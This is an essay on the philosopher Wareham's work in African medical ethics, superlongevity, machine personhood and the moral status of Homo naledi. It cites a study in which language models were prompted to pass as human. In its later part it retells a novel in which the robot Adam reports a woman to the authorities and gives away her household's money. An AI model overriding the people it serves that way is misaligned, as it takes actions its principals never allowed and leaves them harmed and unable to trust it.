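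*Medical Cosmopolitanism* (Gantsho and Wareham, 2020) presents a version of Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek's debunking argument against partiality. Natural selection favours beliefs that help people survive, whether or not they are true. People who believe they should favour their family help their own genes to spread, so this belief would probably have evolved even if it were false. A belief in impartiality has no such explanation and is therefore less suspect. The argument works best against favouring relatives and has much less force in Metz's medical example, because doctors are not usually related to their patients. It may also undermine the belief that suffering is bad, which most impartial theories need, since natural selection could equally explain that belief.

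Wareham proposes that philosophers develop impartial African theories, and sketches some, rather than concluding that African medical ethics fails. Such theories have precedents, since Msibi counts both Wiredu and Gyekye as defenders of impartiality, and Molefe reads Wiredu as keeping partiality out of strictly moral questions. Wareham's two papers of 2017 are consistent, because a duty to explore African ideas does not require accepting them. But an African theory without partiality has to differ from Western theories in some other way, or exploring it will only confirm what Western philosophers already thought.

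### Teaching bioethics and sharing out health workers

In *Towards an indigenous African bioethics* (2013), Kevin Behrens, Wareham's colleague at the Steve Biko Centre, called for a bioethics built on African ideas. He argued that it would restore dignity and enrich the wider debate, and that Africans would be more likely to accept it. He wanted to keep principlism, the standard framework of respect for autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm, but revise it to include community and harmonious relationships.

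Behrens and Wareham then began a project to bring African moral thought into bioethics teaching, which they describe in *Toward an Africanized Bioethics Curriculum* (2020). They note that many bioethicists had written about Africa's health problems, but only a handful from the perspective of African moral thought. Behrens's point about acceptance resembles the reason Wareham gave in his thesis for arguing from other people's values. Such a course could show students why a patient's relatives may matter more than a strict focus on autonomy suggests. Some will later decide who gets dialysis, so they also need to hear the case against partiality.

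Wareham and Luvuyo Gantsho, a master's student at the centre Wareham had joined in 2014, wrote an article that took an impartial approach to the global shortage of health workers. Sub-Saharan Africa has 25 per cent of the world's disease burden and 4 per cent of its health workers, while the Americas have 10 per cent of the burden and 37 per cent of the workers. Relative to disease burden, the Americas have about 23 times as many health workers as sub-Saharan Africa.

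Gantsho and Wareham take the principle of justice in medical ethics to require health workers to use their skills to correct unfair distributions. They add the cosmopolitan claim that distance does not weaken a duty to help. They conclude that health workers from rich countries have a duty to work in poorer countries that are short of staff. Nobody should force them to go, other duties can outweigh this one, and it does not apply to countries with plenty of staff, such as Cuba.

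One objection is that health workers owe their service to the country that has benefited them. Gantsho and Wareham answer that rich countries also benefit from poor ones, for example by employing doctors whom poorer countries trained and by buying minerals whose sale finances war in the Congo. This reply shows that people in rich countries have debts abroad, but it cannot explain why a nurse should repay hers by moving, since a plumber whose mobile phone contains those minerals has much the same debt.

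Gantsho and Wareham take more seriously the suggestion that a doctor could do more good by staying at home and giving away part of her salary. They concede that if donations met the need, this would override the duty to go. But money may not help where there is nobody to hire. In Singer's example, a passer-by must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, and Gantsho and Wareham add that paying someone else to do it works only if someone else can swim. Over a longer period, though, donations can also pay to train people who could do the work. The duty they propose is therefore most convincing for health workers who would teach, or fill a post that nobody local could fill for years.

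### Superlongevity

*Superlongevity and African Ethics* (Wareham, 2025) applies African ethics to ageing. Wareham argues that African theories give rise to three concerns about "superlongevity", his word for greatly extended human lives, and that each is distinct from a similar objection in Western writing.

The first is that superlongevity challenges identity. Western philosophers often put this in terms of psychology, saying that a woman of 400 might have so little in common with her younger self that she would hardly be the same person. If a person is a person through other persons, her identity is also threatened when she outlives the relatives, neighbours and contemporaries who help to make her who she is, even if her memory is intact.

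Wareham is also concerned that much longer lives are harder to make meaningful. The usual Western worry is boredom, but Akan beliefs, as Wiredu describes them, suggest a different one. In these beliefs, a good life leads to becoming an ancestor, whose memory serves as a moral example to the living. Someone who lived for many centuries would put off that role, perhaps indefinitely.

Life extension could also divide a society, making it harder for people to share a way of life and live in harmony. People who expected to live to 200 would marry, work and save on a different timetable from those who expected to die at 70, and might stop thinking of them as part of the same "we". Unlike the familiar objection that the poor get less than their fair share, this one concerns damage to the relationship between the groups, which compensating the poor with money would not repair.

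Wareham claims that the strength of these objections depends heavily on who gets the technology. This is clearest for social division, because people who all aged slowly would still go through life's stages at the same pace. It is also plausible for identity, since a woman's friends would live as long as she did. It is harder to see for meaning, because if everyone put off becoming an ancestor, everyone would lose whatever that role gives to a life. Wide access would also have to extend across borders, or it would divide a country from its neighbours. The African concerns therefore add to Wareham's earlier fairness argument for public provision, and meeting them would take more than a national health service could deliver.

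He also finds a reason in favour of superlongevity. African theories typically hold that moral excellence increases with age, so people have both a prudential and a moral incentive to live longer and develop their personhood. Metz goes further in "African and East Asian Perspectives on Ageing" (2022), a chapter in Wareham's handbook. He argues that on African and Confucian values only the elderly can be truly virtuous, and that they have a strong claim to life-saving resources.

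The link between age and excellence is probably too weak to support much of this. On Wiredu's account, people become fuller persons through what they do for others, and age matters because doing it takes time. Extra years offer an opportunity, but some people would waste it. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti wrote that people can fail at personhood. A pattern in lives of ordinary length also doesn't show what would happen between the ages of 80 and 200. The Kenyan philosopher D. A. Masolo called the project of becoming a person "always incomplete", which suggests that it has no upper limit, but the gains could still become very small. Gyekye would say that the extra years improve only a person's character. That is still a reason to want them, but Western philosophers can give it too.

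Respect for the old is not universal in Africa. Imafidon describes a belief, common in many sub-Saharan societies, that frail old people stay alive by using witchcraft to take the lives of the young. The belief shows how readily people who live unusually long can come under suspicion, though it does not show that old people are less virtuous than Wareham's sources suppose. Such accusations are a form of the social division that Wareham himself worries about.

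The incentive also creates a problem about who should receive life-saving resources first. If the elderly have a strong claim to them because they are more virtuous, a patient of 150 in a superlongevous society might come before one of 40, who has had far less time to develop virtue. But African perfectionist theories also include a duty to help others become persons, and that duty favours those who would otherwise die young. Where many people die before 60, ordinary medicine would give more of them the chance to become elders than superlongevity would.

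## Whether artificial agents could be persons, 2011 to 2023

Wareham first wrote about artificial agents while he was a doctoral student in Milan. Philosophers were already asking whether robots might matter morally for their own sake, but few had asked whether a robot could matter as much as a human being. Wareham (2011) took up that question in *On the moral equality of artificial agents*. He returned to it in 2020 with an African theory that seems much less favourable to machines.

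### A criterion based on respect

Most moral theorists allow that an alien or an animal could have the high moral status of a person. Wareham divides theories of this status into two kinds. Interest-based theories base it on a being's interests, such as its interest in satisfying its preferences. Respect-based theories base it on a capacity that deserves respect, such as the ability to reason. He rejects interest-based theories because they undermine the belief that all persons are equal. If status depended on interests, someone with more or stronger interests would seem to have a higher status.

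Wareham later described his criterion as the ability to understand moral reasons and act on them. But people also differ in how well they do this. He can reply that everyone above a certain level counts equally, though a defender of interest-based theories could set a minimum level too. Equality therefore gives him less reason to prefer respect-based theories than he supposes.

The 2011 paper then sets an empirical test that artificial agents must pass before they can have a person's rights and duties. Its keywords include "Moral Turing Test". In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A moral version would limit the conversation to questions of right and wrong.

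Any such test will sometimes give the wrong answer, and Wareham thinks that wrongly denying high moral status is much worse than wrongly granting it. Societies that refused to treat slaves, some racial groups and women as equals did something far worse than the ancient Egyptians, who gave cats an extremely high status. His reasoning amounts to a rule for deciding under uncertainty:

treat the agent as a person if p × D > (1 − p) × G

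Here p is the probability that the agent is a person, D is the harm of wrongly denying it that status, and G is the harm of wrongly granting it. If D is ten times G, people should recognise the agent as a person once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the two harms are equal, p must exceed 50 per cent. Wareham gives no figures, and the example of cats makes G look small. But a company could copy a program a million times, and if each copy had a person's claim to protection and aid, wrongly granting that status could do human beings great harm.

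### Species membership and Metz's alternative

The later article appeared online in 2020 and again as a book chapter in 2023. It concerns the threshold for personhood, not moral excellence. Wareham finds that Western theories allow for artificial persons in principle. Some utilitarians tie high status to what John Stuart Mill called higher pleasures, such as enjoying a good book, and other philosophers tie it to moral reasoning. Neither criterion depends on species. Both require only the capacity for such pleasures or reasoning, so people keep their status while they sleep.

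African theories usually give human beings a special place. The most restrictive view Wareham considers makes being human necessary and sufficient for personhood, so no machine could qualify even if it reproduced all human thought and feeling. He calls this view arbitrary and gives the example of an anencephalic infant, who is born without most of its brain. Causing a normally functioning human being to die in order to save the infant would be worse than the reverse, but a theory that gives both the same status cannot explain why.

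A defender of the view could answer that such infants usually die within days, so the other human being has more to lose. Even if the example succeeds, it shows only that being human is not sufficient for personhood. The case for machine personhood must show that being human is not necessary, and Wareham's only argument for this is that requiring it is arbitrary. Elsewhere in the article he mentions an alien that can give and understand moral reasons, which would have been a better example here.

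He then turns to Thaddeus Metz, whose theory gives humans priority without making species the criterion. In *An African Theory of Moral Status* (2011), Metz defines a being with moral status as one that people can wrong. Someone who destroys a football may wrong its owner, but not the ball. Metz thinks this status comes in degrees, since a bus driver who has to hit either a mouse or an adult human should hit the mouse. On his theory, a being's status rises with its capacity for communal relationships with humans.

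Metz has a good reason to rely on capacity, since hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement plainly matter morally even though they take part in no community. He criticizes the philosopher Nel Noddings's early ethic of care on similar grounds, because it implies that people have no direct duty to aid starving strangers they have no contact with.

Persons have strong capacities to be both subjects and objects of communal relationships. A being can be a subject if it can identify with others as a "we" and show them solidarity. It can be an object if typical humans can include it in their "we", sympathise with it, and benefit or harm it.

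| | Can be an object | Can be a subject | Moral status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | None |
| Wild animal | To some degree | Usually not | Partial |
| Human with severe dementia | Strongly | No | Higher than an animal's |
| Typical adult human | Strongly | Yes | Full |

The theory explains why many people think they owe more to a severely disabled human than to a chimpanzee with similar abilities. Wareham finds this attractive but has doubts, asking whether a charming mammal would matter more than an ugly one and whether a disfigured or disagreeable person would matter less. Molefe (2017), in *A critique of Thad Metz's African theory of moral status*, gives four reasons to doubt the theory.

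Wareham asks what would follow if Metz were right and people met a machine that seemed to care about them. He does not defend Metz's theory against such criticism or argue that artificial persons exist or will exist. As in his doctorate, he argues from a moral premise he need not share. Metz's theory is demanding here because it requires the machine to be able to relate to human beings, so a society of robots that cared only for one another would not qualify.

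### Whether a machine could care

A machine would need sympathy and a sense of togetherness with others to be a subject. Wareham takes the strongest objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Block imagined a machine that finds each of its replies in a huge stored list. If computers only manipulate symbols in these ways, a machine could simulate sympathy perfectly without feeling anything.

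Wareham answers that some artificial agents may be organic or partly organic, and that the objection applies only to machines. This is true but doesn't address the most likely case, an ordinary computer. For computers, he relies on his earlier point that wrongly denying moral status is the worse mistake, so an agent that appears to care should get the benefit of the doubt.

He also borrows the philosopher Mark Bedau's argument that an unthinking device would have to store more pieces of information than the universe has elementary particles to pass a Turing test. The arithmetic is sound for a machine like Block's. Even if only two words made sense at each point, a conversation of 300 words could go 2³⁰⁰ ways, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ particles. Wareham supposes that faking moral feeling would take at least as much storage, and concludes that a machine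 that consistently shows such feeling very probably has it.

But Bedau's argument rules out only machines that look up their replies. A large language model calculates each word from the words before it, using numbers that its developers adjusted during training. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 405 billion of these numbers, which fit easily on existing computers.

Such models can already pass a Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a human and an AI system at the same time, and then had to choose the human. The researchers told some of the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human. They told others to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison,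 they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose the AI system as the human at these rates:

| System | Instructions | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | With persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its own fixed rules | 23% |
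| GPT-4o | Without persona | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent. With the persona, GPT-4.5 therefore seemed more human than the actual humans did.

The test did not measure moral feeling. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, and Wareham has in mind an agent that shows sympathy consistently, not just for five minutes. But the effect of the persona counts against his argument, because it shows that a machine's appearance can change a great deal while its capacities stay the same. GPT-4.5's score doubled when the researchers told it how to behave, and a few lines about slang and punctuation can hardly have doubled its capacity for sympathy. The humans lost to it nearly three times in four, though they could presumably care about others.

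A defender of Wareham could say that language models are not the unthinking devices Bedau had in mind, since they calculate their replies and may understand something as they do. That is possible, but the evidence would have to come from how the models work, not from the storage a look-up list would need. Without Bedau's argument, Wareham has to rely on giving the machine the benefit of the doubt. This still justifies some caution, but a friendly manner raises the probability p only slightly when a machine has learned from human writing and its makers have told it to seem human.

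Wareham's main example was a different kind of machine, a computer model of the human brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project aimed to build one, and its founder, Henry Markram, predicted that it would "behave very much as a human does". If a machine copied the brain's workings, its behaviour would be better evidence of feeling, because those workings produce feeling in people.

The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole brain, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. It had received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. More than 150 scientists had signed a letter protesting its direction and management, and in 2015 its board disbanded the three-person executive committee, which included Markram. The project produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and a research platform called EBRAINS.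 EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes an outside panel's verdict on the ten years as strongly positive.

Wareham's argument is conditional, so the failure to simulate a brain does not refute it. But the machines that now talk like people came from learning algorithms, which he mentions only briefly. Their behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling than a simulated brain's would have been.

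### Whether people could care about a machine

Metz's theory also requires that humans be able to treat the machine as one of their own. Wareham argues that they could do this even though it is not flesh and blood, since film and television audiences already sympathise with artificial characters, such as the robot Chappie and Maeve in *Westworld*, and people treat real robots as companions. He adds that the machine need not care about humans in return, since Metz gives high status to humans who cannot return anyone's care.

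Fiction is weak evidence here, because the audience learns from the story that the character has an inner life, and a human actor often plays the part. The reactions of people who know they are dealing with a robot are better evidence. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) mention reports that soldiers gave medals to damaged bomb-disposal robots and held funerals for them.

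Even this attachment may not be enough. Metz compares how far people could identify with different beings if they had full information about them, so sympathy that rests on a mistake should not count. An object of communal relationships must also be something that people can benefit or harm. If a robot has no experiences and nothing can go well or badly for it, it cannot be harmed, even if a soldier grieves for it. Wareham treats being a subject and being an object as separate requirements, but a machine without an inner life might fail to meet either.

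### Whether anyone should make one

Wareham concludes that artificial agents could in principle be persons even on Metz's theory. Creating them would then raise concerns like those about bringing a child into the world, and perhaps worse ones, since people might fear, envy or exclude them. He wants researchers to explain how they would prevent this and how humans might welcome such beings into communal relationships. Welcoming them may even be necessary for humans to attain personhood in the sense of moral excellence.

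Bryson (2018), in *Patiency is not a virtue*, argues that people have a duty not to build machines to which they would owe duties. She accepts that people could build such machines, or AI that acts morally, but considers neither desirable. She assumes that ethics is the behaviour that maintains a society, and doubts that any coherent ethics would make it right to give AI this standing.

Wareham and Bryson are closer on policy than they seem, because Wareham also puts a heavy burden on anyone who wants to create artificial persons. Bryson's advice not to build such machines would avoid both of the mistakes Wareham worries about, since a machine that doesn't exist can't be wronged. The advice helps less if someone builds one anyway, perhaps by accident, which is the situation Wareham considers.

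Their deeper disagreement is over whether a machine's status can be discovered. Wareham treats it as something people could get wrong, as slave owners did with slaves. Bryson thinks nobody can discover it, because societies keep remaking both their machines and their ethics. Her view has trouble explaining why the slave owners were wrong, since their society lasted a long time while denying slaves' moral equality. But slaves already existed and could suffer, whereas engineers can still decide what machines will be like.

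### Two fictional robots

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei also apply African ethics to machines but reach different conclusions. They compare two robots from novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is a loyal companion to a sick girl and becomes close to her family. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient and brilliant at moral reasoning. He lives with a couple, Charlie and Miranda. He reports Miranda to the authorities for lying in court to convict a man who had raped her friend, and gives away the money the couple depend on. She goes to prison, and Charlie destroys him.

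According to Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, Adam is a person on a Kantian view because he can reason morally, and on a utilitarian view because he can feel pleasure and pain. But he is not a person on their African view, which requires communing with others and virtues such as loyalty and compassion. Klara meets both requirements, so she is a person on that view even if she feels nothing.

They disagree with Wareham, who follows Metz in holding that the capacity for communal relationships is enough for a person's full status. They hold that status also depends on how far an individual uses the capacity and achieves morally excellent relationships. This is close to the view that a being must have some moral excellence to have a person's full status, which Wareham thought no philosopher had held. They sometimes write as though Adam lacked the capacity itself, in which case Wareham could agree with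 them about him. But Charlie and Miranda later decide that Adam had cared for them in his own way. If Charlie and Miranda are right, Adam had the capacity and used it badly, and he would probably be a person on Wareham's reading of Metz.

Wareham's premise is better for deciding who has basic rights. If status depended on good relationships, a surly recluse would have less protection than a popular neighbour, and Metz's hermits would again be at risk. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei soften this result by insisting that humans who fail to become persons still matter morally. They also say that Adam was not a mere object and that Charlie was wrong to smash him.

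Their view has a practical advantage because anyone who lives with a robot can see whether it behaves as a loyal friend, while nobody can directly see whether it feels anything. The objection from Searle and Block does not apply, because the view does not require feeling. However, the view also implies that a robot with no experiences could rank above one that suffers.

They also give humans priority. Other things being equal, they would save a human rather than an improved Klara, even if she related to people better than any human could. Wareham argues that an artificial person could have the same moral status as a human one, so he would need some further reason to prefer the human.

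### The remains of *Homo naledi*

Between his two papers on AI, Wareham considered non-human persons who may really have existed. Researchers found the remains of *Homo naledi*, a small-brained relative of modern humans, in the Dinaledi caves in South Africa. In *On the moral status of hominins* (2019), he argued for a pro tanto duty (one that stronger reasons can outweigh) not to excavate the remains, according to the abstract on PhilPeople.

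Koplin and Gyngell (2020), in *Emerging moral status issues*, summarise his reasoning. *Homo naledi* were probably persons and seem to have had wishes about where they and their families would lie after death. People have a duty not to violate those wishes, so researchers should not disturb the remains without good reason. If the research is valuable enough to go ahead, they should treat the remains with respect.

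Berger, Makhubela and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi* that the caves were a graveyard. The journal eLife described deliberate burial by a species with so small a brain as a potential landmark finding, but its reviewers were divided over the evidence. Burial would support Wareham's claim that these beings were persons. It would be less direct evidence of what the dead had wanted, since the survivors chose where to put the bodies. Researchers need to excavate to find out whether anyone buried the dead there, so they may have to disturb some remains before they know how strong the duty to leave them alone is.
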